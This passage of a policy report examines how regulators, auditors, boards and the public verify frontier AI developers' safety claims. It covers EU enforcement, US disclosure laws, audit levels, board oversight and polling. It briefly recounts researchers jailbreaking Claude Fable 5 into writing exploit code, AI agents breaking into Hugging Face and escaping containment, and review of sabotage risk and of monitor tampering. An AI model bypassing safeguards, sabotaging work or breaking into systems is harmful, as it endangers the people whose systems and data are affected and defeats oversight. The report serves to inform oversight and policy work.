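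In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify such claims, for instance about computing use and evaluation results, and to use its full range of penalties if companies do not comply.

Regulators need enough staff to check developers' claims. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written before enforcement began, cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the Office's planned staffing and budget inadequate. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Office has some outside help, including a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement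 of AI Act transparency rules*. The Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may know about tests that a company left out of its reports.

### American disclosure laws and the Evolv case

In the United States, states have acted before the federal government. California's frontier AI statute, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report on their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. It also forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law as passed in 2025 does not require an outside audit, so regulators may have trouble detecting false statements.

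New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, will impose similar duties from January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act under much older law. It requires companies to have a reasonable basis for objective claims about their products before making those claims. The amount of evidence needed depends on factors such as the kind of claim, the harm if it is false, the cost of proving it and what experts in the field would expect. A company that says tests support its claim must have test results that support it.

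The FTC applied this rule to a safety product in 2024. Evolv Technologies sold AI-based scanners to schools and claimed they could detect weapons while ignoring harmless items such as laptops and water bottles. According to the FTC's complaint, a student in New York State carried a seven-inch knife past an Evolv scanner and stabbed another student. School officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed not to make unsupported claims about its scanners' accuracy and to let some schools cancel their contracts.

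Evolv's scanner could catch more knives or raise fewer false alarms over laptops, but not both at the level the school had been led to expect. AI developers face the same trade-off when they set the sensitivity of a monitor or filter. A company that advertises how many attacks its filter stops gives an incomplete account of the filter's performance unless it also reports how many harmless requests the filter blocks.

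The reasonable-basis rule suits untested techniques because it puts the burden of proof on the company. But regulators mostly enforce it after customers have bought the product, and it covers only the claims a company makes, so a developer that says little about its monitor needs little evidence for it. The rule is also hard to enforce against vague praise. OpenAI's description of Astra as the most aligned model in the world sounds like a claim a test could confirm, but a company might defend such a phrase as opinion.

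### The restriction of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government showed that it could take a model off the market without a law written for that purpose. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

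On 12 June, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

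The concern was a report from researchers at Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they had prompted Fable 5 past its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks and found that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

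This comparison is good evidence that the Amazon report had not revealed a new danger. It is weaker evidence that the safeguards worked, because a technique that unlocks harmless tasks today might, with more work, unlock harmful ones. Anthropic answered that it had deliberately set its filters to block many probably harmless requests, so that a small breach would reach only those. It also pointed out that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards before launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour.

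Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. Like OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face attack, this result concerns only a weakness that the developer already knew about.

Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If they thought so of the old safeguards, that view does not explain why the government restricted the model. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to selected US organisations, citing "significant progress" in talks with the company. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Outsiders can't tell how much that decision depended on the new filter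 and how much on Anthropic's promises of closer cooperation.

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that an executive order from earlier that month had in practice created a licensing system. The order set up voluntary testing, but Ball said nobody knew the system's requirements, including the officials running it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also appeared to be limited to a small group of American companies at the government's request.

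Ball thought the danger was real and that the government was right to act on it. His objection was that officials without a standard would keep refusing, because refusal was the only answer they could be sure was safe. He expected this to be costly, since a developer earns back much of a model's training cost in its first few months on the market. He also thought that developers needed experience from wide use to learn how to set their safeguards. (His post carries a disclaimer that it does not express OpenAI's views.)

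The government restored Fable 5 before anyone had published a standard, which contradicts part of this but supports his main complaint. NASA told SpaceX what it had to demonstrate, while another AI developer reading about Fable 5 would learn only that it is possible to satisfy the government, not how to do it.

Anthropic agreed that governments had no accepted standard for when to act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which scores each one on four questions:

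- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how little skill and effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone could find or obtain it.

The Amazon technique would score low on the first question if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. Such a scale would help officials and companies respond in proportion to a bypass they have found. They couldn't use it to estimate how likely someone is to find a worse one, which is what a regulator most needs to know before a release. The companies writing the scale also have an interest in how severe their own failures look.

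### Testing by invitation

Much outside checking of frontier models depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. The UK's AI Security Institute has no legal power to make a developer submit a model, yet it has often had better access than regulators. In the spring of 2026, the institute had already tested Claude Mythos Preview while European officials, who had met with Anthropic four or five times about the model, still could not say whether they would get access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* presents this as an uncomfortable dependence on companies' goodwill. The European Commission's powers to compel access came into force a few months later.

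Companies have reasons to prefer a skilled tester that cannot punish them. It can find flaws they want to fix, and they can speak to it more freely than to an agency that may fine them. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic promised designated US government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff to help with the tests. This arrangement can produce very good evidence, but the tester knows that a developer that dislikes the findings can offer less access or help next time.

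Other reviewers examine a developer's written argument. In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage work it was given. METR agreed that the risk was very low, though not negligible, but disagreed with parts of the argument. Such disagreements matter most for the next model. If a reviewer accepts a conclusion mainly because the model is too weak to do much harm, that reason will stop applying as models improve, even if the company reuses every other argument.

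A reviewer can also find faults but be unable to confirm that the company has fixed them, as happened to METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI.

### Four levels of audit

People who hear that outsiders have checked a model can easily overestimate what the check involved. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The auditor takes much of what the company says on trust at the lower levels, but checks more of it directly as the levels rise and eventually allows for the possibility that the company is lying.

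| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor can see | What the audit can support | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | One system, through its ordinary interface, with some safeguards switched off, and a few internal documents | Standard tests found no dangerous ability or glaring safety failure | Practices that differ from the documents; other systems; anything the company hides |
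| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Several systems in more depth, incident records, safety cases and staff | The company ran its tests as described and followed its own release rules | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; careful fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | The company conducted no large training run that it failed to disclose | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
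| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything above, plus secure records from the hardware and surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it was trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say their cost estimates are very uncertain. Several contributors work for organisations that test or audit AI and might gain business from the proposal, but the paper states openly how little the cheaper audits can establish.

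The researchers think the third level is at least very difficult today and the fourth infeasible. To rule out secret training runs, an auditor needs a reliable account of how a company used all of its computing power, and the tools for producing one are immature. The auditor also needs automatic monitoring that follows every important system as it changes, and secure ways to examine trade secrets. The fourth level adds records that nobody can alter undetected, checks on the chips, and several audit teams that work independently of one another. In January 2026, the researchers thought the third level might be ready by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

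They want auditors to examine whole companies to avoid what they call abstraction errors, in which someone tests one component and draws a conclusion about the whole system or organisation. In the Hugging Face breach, for example, the attack came from an internal evaluation that ran without ChatGPT's safeguards. A first-level audit of ChatGPT in the spring of 2026 could therefore have correctly found those safeguards in good order. A second-level auditor would have interviewed staff and read incident records, and might have learned of the warnings in May and June. A third-level auditor would have been able to see every evaluation.

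Auditors who inspect only a sample of a company's evaluations can miss those that lack monitoring. For example, if a company runs 200 evaluations and one lacks monitoring, an auditor who inspects 20 at random has a 10% chance of finding it. If five lack monitoring, the chance of finding at least one is about 41%. Auditors can do better by choosing the riskiest evaluations, but they depend on the company to identify those accurately.

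An audit can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want every conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and to expire when those conditions change. This answers the objection that the model would be replaced before a careful review was finished. The auditor could examine slow-changing matters, such as decision-making, once or twice a year and leave daily changes to automatic checks. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to require another review.

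### Who should judge

In most industries the company under review pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy. A contract can forbid payment that depends on the result, but an auditor may still hope for more work. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and would require a waiting period for people who move between the auditor and the company. Audits at the third level would need funding from a source other than the company. For the lower levels, they want the field to find alternatives to client payment before it grows much larger, and they hope for progress by the end of 2026.

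Because there are so few frontier developers, it is harder for auditors to be financially independent of them. Outside AI, rules often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor whose clients all paid equal fees would need at least seven to stay below 15%. The drafters of the EU code's safety chapter had only about 5 to 15 companies in mind, so even if just two auditing firms split these companies, they could struggle to meet that limit without other work. A firm with plenty of other work would be less dependent on any one developer, but might have fewer AI specialists.

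Government reviewers avoid this conflict because taxpayers fund them. They can also compel answers, and voters can hold the politicians above them to account, which they can't do with a private auditor. Those are strong reasons to leave the final decision about public risk to a government, but they don't guarantee good judgment. Ball writes that officials hired a new head for CAISI in 2026 and dismissed him within days, and that its staff were reportedly under orders to stop work for much of the period after Mythos appeared. An agency in that condition lacks the knowledge to use its authority, and a minister may restrict or release a model for reasons unrelated to its safety.

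Political pressure can also come from abroad. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences after it announced a large fine against Google under a law other than the AI Act. Researchers and campaigners still urged the Commission to use its new powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which joined that appeal, expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years. By late November, the published steps against OpenAI and Anthropic were still only requests for information.

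Google DeepMind and Anthropic are among the companies calling for industry-led safety standards, according to MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*. They have a serious argument, since their engineers know the systems best and can revise a technical standard faster than a legislature can amend a law. Ball doubted that a standard written by the administration in June would still be relevant by September. But a company that helps write a standard can make sure that it already passes, and its competitors may have the same reason to keep the standard low. Anthropic wants the resulting rules written into "strong regulation" that applies equally to every frontier developer.

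Brundage and colleagues propose that a non-profit body set standards for auditors, with the power to withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. A government would have to approve the standards before they took effect. The proposal is modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American companies' accounts. Such a body could hire specialists more easily than a ministry and would be harder for a single developer to influence than an auditor paid directly by that developer. The government would still need enough expertise of its own to recognise and reject weak standards.

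## What boards are told and what they can verify

An auditor's report on an AI developer usually goes first to the company that ordered it. The company's directors can act on the report against management's wishes, but they depend on management for most of what they know about a safeguard.

### How a claim reaches OpenAI's directors

Suppose OpenAI's engineers build a new monitor and conclude that it makes a model safe enough to release. Their evidence goes first to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, this group recommends which safeguards the release needs, senior management approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. OpenAI says in a separate safety update that management makes the final decision.

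The directors may therefore hear about the monitor only after the advisory group has assessed it and management has decided. This order is practical, since part-time directors could not assess every safeguard themselves, but it means that everyone who reviews the monitor before them works for the company. When OpenAI introduced the first version of its framework in late 2023, the chief executive appointed the group's members for one-year terms, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. A member with doubts about a launch may hesitate to press them with the chief executive, who decides whether to reappoint that member.

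Even honest summaries lose information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious doubt about the monitor has an 80% chance of being passed on at each of three handovers: from the engineers to the advisory group, from the group to management, and from management to the committee. The committee then hears of the doubt with probability 0.8³, or about 51%. If private talks with safety staff gave the committee an independent 50% chance of hearing of it, the overall probability would rise to about 76%. The gain would be smaller if one manager could discourage people from speaking up both in the reporting chain and in the private talks.

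OpenAI said in 2024 that its committee and board had reviewed the safety assessment of its model o1, and that the committee would meet regularly with the safety and security teams and keep receiving reports on technical assessments and on monitoring after release. Those reports are internal, so outsiders can't tell whether they include what share of activity a monitor covers or how long staff take to respond to an alert.

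The committee has become more independent since its creation. In May 2024, OpenAI named four directors to lead it, including Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it would review (OpenAI, 2024). That September, the company reorganised it without him and made Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, its chair. A chair with that training can recognise weak tests that many directors could not.

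In an update for the 2025 AI summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) described the committee as overseeing major model releases. According to the company, the committee and the full board can delay a release until their safety concerns are addressed. Managers can also stop a release themselves. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the public explanations came from its head of safety systems and Altman, and neither said whether the committee played any part.

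Directors are in a stronger position if they have their own advisers. OpenAI's committee consulted former cybersecurity officials during its first review in 2024. However, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework says only that the company "may" seek outside opinions, and describes them as helping the Safety Advisory Group. An expert who reports to that group can improve the evidence, but if the group leaves out the expert's main objection, the directors might never learn of it.

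The framework also gives a role to the board of OpenAI Ireland, which is legally the provider of OpenAI's most advanced models in the EU. Its directors oversee severe risks for EU purposes, and material changes to the framework go to them as well as to the Safety and Security Committee. They presumably depend on the American company for nearly all their technical evidence.

### Anthropic's directors and the trust that elects them

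Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic described the arrangement in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trustees have no financial interest in the company and can remove the directors they elect, but they cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves.

The trust's influence over a release is therefore indirect. Trustees who thought a safeguard was inadequate would have to persuade the directors or replace some of them. Directors may listen because they could be replaced, but replacing them could easily take longer than the few days before a launch.

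Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out its rules for severe risks. Under the 2025 version, which Anthropic has since rewritten, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided whether to release a model that had reached a new level of danger. They had to share their decision and the underlying report with the board and the trust before going ahead. This gave directors and trustees a chance to object, but both groups received the same document from the same managers.

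The board also has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither made his career in AI research, but Narasimhan works in an industry that must test whole products on patients before selling them. That experience is useful when managers bring him test results for parts of a system.

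Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He regards the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Anthropic's defenders can reply that the arrangement protects cautious directors from investors, whom the company warns that it may delay or abandon opportunities for its mission, even at their expense. This helps directors who already believe a safeguard is too weak, but directors still need someone to show them that it is.

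### What OpenAI's former directors said

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, and he returned within days. In May 2024, Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove him, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She said this left directors almost unable to judge how well those processes worked, and that the board learned of ChatGPT's release in 2022 from Twitter.

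Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote a book about Altman, described one case in 2025. In her account, Altman told directors in late 2022 that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the joint board had approved only one. If this is accurate, Toner caught the error by asking for the approval records, which required no knowledge of machine learning.

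Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined OpenAI's board after the dismissal, rejected the former directors' account in *The Economist*. They cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had concluded that concerns about product safety were not the reason for Altman's removal. They also pointed out that ChatGPT began as a research project and used a model that had already been available for more than eight months. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. The review's conclusion about the board's motives doesn't settle whether particular statements to the board were accurate.

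Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, produced sworn testimony about part of the quarrel. In an October 2025 deposition, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former board member, confirmed that he wrote a memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. He said that much of his material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He conceded that he had relied on second-hand knowledge and had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is. His testimony is good evidence of what he told other directors, but weaker evidence that each accusation was true.

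Nobody disputes that the directors dismissed Altman over his candour and that he returned. People disagree about whether he misled the directors on safety, and the witnesses all have a stake in the answer. The former directors are defending a decision that failed, the current board is defending the chief executive it kept, and Musk owns a competitor. The events also predate OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and its board committee, so they aren't evidence of how well the present system works.

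### What Delaware law expects of directors

OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, whose directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee their company's central risks. Lawyers call lawsuits over this duty Caremark claims, after a 1996 case. To win, stockholders generally have to show that the board either made no real attempt to set up a reporting system for such a risk or had one and consciously ignored the warnings. Mondaq (2021) quotes a judge who called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law" on which to win a judgment.

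After the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing stockholders sued the company's directors for failing to oversee aircraft safety. Morgan Zurn, a judge on the Delaware Court of Chancery, let the claim proceed in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). The stockholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not discuss it regularly, and that managers reported on it only when they chose to. According to The D&O Diary (2021), Zurn found they had sufficiently alleged that the board had no mechanism for overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored warning signs between the first and the second. Boeing could point to the FAA's approval of the aircraft, but that did not show that the directors had a way of monitoring safety themselves.

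Zurn was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she had to assume that the stockholders' specific allegations were true. According to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, she found that a majority of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability on all but one of the claims, and she dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers. The directors then settled for $237.5 million, as JD Supra reports. No court decided whether they had breached their duty. In the settlement, Boeing agreed to add a director with safety experience and to give employees who did certification work for the FAA a separate channel for raising concerns.

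A board can approve an untested safeguard without breaching its duty of oversight. If OpenAI's committee put a new monitor on its agenda, heard regularly how it performed and followed up on bad news, its members would probably be protected even if the monitor failed. A board that first discussed monitoring after an agent had broken into another company would look more like Boeing's board. If directors heard that staff had taken hours to stop an escaped agent and never asked what had changed, they could face a claim that they ignored a warning.

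Holland & Knight's *Recent Delaware Decision Highlights Heightened Board Oversight Requirements in Caremark Cases* (2021) describes aircraft safety as a "mission critical" risk for Boeing and advises boards to review their committees' charters and the reports they regularly receive. A court would have to decide whether containing a frontier model is as critical to an AI developer, but a company that warns of catastrophe would find it hard to deny that it is.

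Independent directors can be held personally liable, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing* (2021), so they have a reason to insist on regular reports. The law is much less strict about what those reports contain. A committee could receive a summary every quarter that gives each safeguard's miss rate but not how often the safeguards fail together. The lawsuits against directors also seek money for the company, so a victory would not compensate someone whose data an AI agent had stolen.

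Board minutes are normally secret, but stockholders can use Delaware law to demand certain company records. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) advises directors to document their oversight in a form they can produce if stockholders demand it. According to Weil (2021), the court in the Boeing case thought it reasonable to infer that any evidence in the directors' favour missing from the documents Boeing handed over did not exist.

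The possibility that stockholders will demand a board's records and use them in court encourages boards to keep better records, but also to write them with a judge in mind. A line in the minutes saying that the committee "discussed monitoring" shows that the subject came up, but not whether anyone asked a difficult question. Stockholders tend to demand records after something has gone wrong, so the published records are skewed towards failures, as accident inquiries are.

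### The White House accord

In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a common safety plan that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Under the accord, each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended access to other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator then checks the controls as well. An independent board committee receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

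The auditor's direct line to the committee is the most useful part for directors. It gives them a second source of information that doesn't have to pass through management, provided the auditor is free to choose what to examine and report.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, and that the companies will meet to develop standards themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it also does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, including audits at different AI Assurance Levels. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, so she has a commercial interest in stricter requirements, but the accord does lack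 these definitions.

The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December, task force members met the companies and set the first dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
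| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still describes the accord as nonbinding, so a company that misses a deadline faces embarrassment but no penalty under the accord.

The companies have to hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditors will presumably apply. Hiring early could help, because an experienced auditor may spot a control that nobody could check in practice. But Desai warns that an audit firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls it is reviewing. An auditor hired before the standards exist could easily be asked to help write them.

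The accord could still matter in court. If an auditor warns a board committee in writing and the committee does nothing, stockholders who later obtain the report could cite it as evidence that the directors ignored a warning. That gives directors a good reason to act on the report, but it may also tempt a company to limit what its auditor examines.

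## How the public judges safety claims

The auditors that companies hire under the White House accord will report to board committees, and the public may never read what they find. Most people have to judge a developer's safety claims by who makes them, who has checked them and news coverage. Pollsters have often asked Americans who they trust with AI, but much less often whether they believe a particular claim. The two can differ, since a person can distrust OpenAI and still think its monitor works.

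### Whom people trust to judge a model

In June 2026, during the government's dispute with Anthropic over Claude Fable 5, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 US adults whom they trusted more to determine whether the model was safe (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). Most (56%) said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Those who took a side favored the US government over Anthropic by about two to one, 30% to 14%.

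Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) adds that Republicans favoured the government over Anthropic by 38% to 9%, and that Democrats also trusted the government more, even under a Republican administration. The firm dates the survey to 18–19 June in one place and 18–29 June in another. If the longer period is right, some people answered after the government had begun to relax its restrictions.

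Verasight also asked about the motives behind regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry. It found that 43% of respondents thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, 15% saw both motives equally, and 33% didn't know enough to say. However, a company with selfish motives can still propose a good rule or build a good safeguard.

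Anthropic, an AI developer, commissioned the largest survey, in which YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). Of those surveyed, 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. The figure was 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. Anthropic had little reason to invent such a poor result for its own industry, though the result supports its case for mandatory independent testing.

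Three polls from autumn 2026 also found low trust, but using different questions. They are Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) and a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

| Source | When and whom | Subject of the question | Result |
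|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | November–December 2025; 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over | Trust in AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used | 15% trust them |
| The Straits Times (Reuters/Ipsos) | Four days to 20 September 2026; 1,277 US adults | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm | 73% worry that they haven't |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026; US adults | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 24% have a lot or some; 74% have little or none |
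| Pew Research Center | November 2026; US adults | Confidence in tech leaders to act in the public's best interests | 33% have confidence |

These figures don't show that trust rose from 15% to 33% over the year. Letting companies decide the future of a technology requires a lot of trust, and "tech leaders" include people who have nothing to do with AI. None of the four questions mentioned a safety technique or the evidence for one.

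People are clearer about who should do the testing. Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, asked who should test AI systems for safety before release. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 72% wanted independent experts to do it, 48% the government and 37% the companies themselves. These figures add up to more than 100%, so people could evidently choose more than one answer, and many must have wanted companies to keep testing their own models as long as someone else tested them too.

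### How the choice of answers shapes the result

Verasight made people choose between the government and a company, but a survey by the policy institute RAND offered more options. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 US adults what they would trust to manage the most powerful AI systems: the American government, a foreign government, a private company, a partnership between government and business, a partnership of several countries, or no oversight. People preferred the two kinds of partnership, even though they had earlier said that American dominance in AI was very important. The government's lead in the Verasight poll may therefore mean only that people preferred it to a company.

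Support for a policy also depends on the alternative the pollster offers. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June. In it, 57% preferred banning a local data centre to having one with no AI rules, but 38% preferred the ban when the alternative was a data centre with safety rules. A majority favoured federal oversight in all eight questions about it, but the size of that majority varied with the wording, from 59% for national-security testing to 78% for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation.

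Some poll questions are worded as if the hardest part were already done. Verasight found that 80% of respondents would let the federal government block an AI system "found to pose a risk", but the question left out how anyone would find the risk and how sure they would have to be. The AI Policy Institute found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. In its report, the institute acknowledges that reliable shutdown is an unsolved problem and that the question named no mechanism. The answers show that people want the result, but not how many would believe a company that claimed to have built such a switch.

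The wording of surveys by organisations that campaign on AI also needs careful reading. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that three-quarters of 2,000 US adults wanted strong regulation, and that they preferred oversight like that of medicines to industry self-regulation. People probably associate medicines with clinical trials, which test the whole product on patients. They may not know that American regulators let most medical devices onto the market because the devices resemble older ones.

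### What people choose when they have to trade one thing for another

Most people will say they want safety if they don't have to give anything up for it. In a conjoint experiment, they have to choose between packages that differ in several ways at once, and researchers work out how much each feature affected the choice.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a survey experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, three pairs each about the workplace, policing and warfare, and picked one proposal from each pair. A computer randomly decided whether each proposal aimed to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the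 rules would be national or international.

Because the features were assigned at random, proposals that aimed at safety were otherwise the same, on average, as those that aimed at innovation, so any difference in how often people picked them must come from the aim. Across all seven countries, people picked a proposal about 12 percentage points more often if it aimed at safety. The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were each about a quarter as large.

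The 12-point gap understates the preference a little. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim couldn't affect the choice. In the other 57%, the gap is 0.12 ÷ 0.57, or about 21 points, so the safety proposal won about 60% of the time. By the same calculation, rules written by governments beat rules written by firms only about 53% of the time.

For comparison, people picked whichever proposal was listed first 56% of the time. The random design keeps this habit from biasing the results, but the habit suggests that many people had no firm view about who should write the rules. About 39% also failed a demanding test of whether they were reading carefully. Those who passed had slightly stronger preferences.

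The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US and weakest in China and India. In China it was so small that it could be due to chance. People in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred government rules, while Brazilians slightly preferred rules from technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. For AI in the workplace, people in the seven countries combined had no clear preference either. A developer can't assume that a promise to regulate itself will be equally unwelcome everywhere.

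People who thought AI was risky or its effects unpredictable cared more about safety, but trust in technology firms had no significant association with support for regulation in general. Anthropic found something similar among the 6% of Americans who used AI daily both at work and at home. They trusted AI companies more than other people did, yet 74% of them wanted the government involved, compared with 71% of Americans overall. A company that earns more trust may therefore face just as much demand for outside rules.

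The experiment shows what people want from regulation, but not whether they believe a company that claims to have met the rules. It also took place seven months before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

### Admitting doubt, bringing in outsiders and calling something new

The best-known experiments on admitting uncertainty suggest that it can reduce public trust only slightly, which is relevant to developers who may fear losing trust if they admit what they haven't tested. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website and one that repeated an earlier result with a national sample. Participants saw figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, some with a statement of uncertainty and some without.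 They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Trust fell mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words, such as a remark that the true figure could be higher or lower, rather than as a numerical range.

If the same holds for AI, a developer would lose less trust by writing that its monitor misses between 5% and 15% of dangerous actions than by writing that it may miss some. But a range implies that somebody has taken measurements. The developer of an untested technique often has to admit that nobody has measured the technique as a whole, which is a more serious gap. People may also be more forgiving of a news site reporting a statistic than of a company describing its own product.

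Surveys offer indirect evidence on whether an audit makes a company's claims more believable. Verasight found that 89% of Americans want independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and in Anthropic's survey, independent experts were almost three times as popular as AI companies. People answering these questions probably imagine an auditor who is free to look at everything, but real auditors may see only part of the evidence and depend on the company for their fees. People who learn this may not give the audit much weight.

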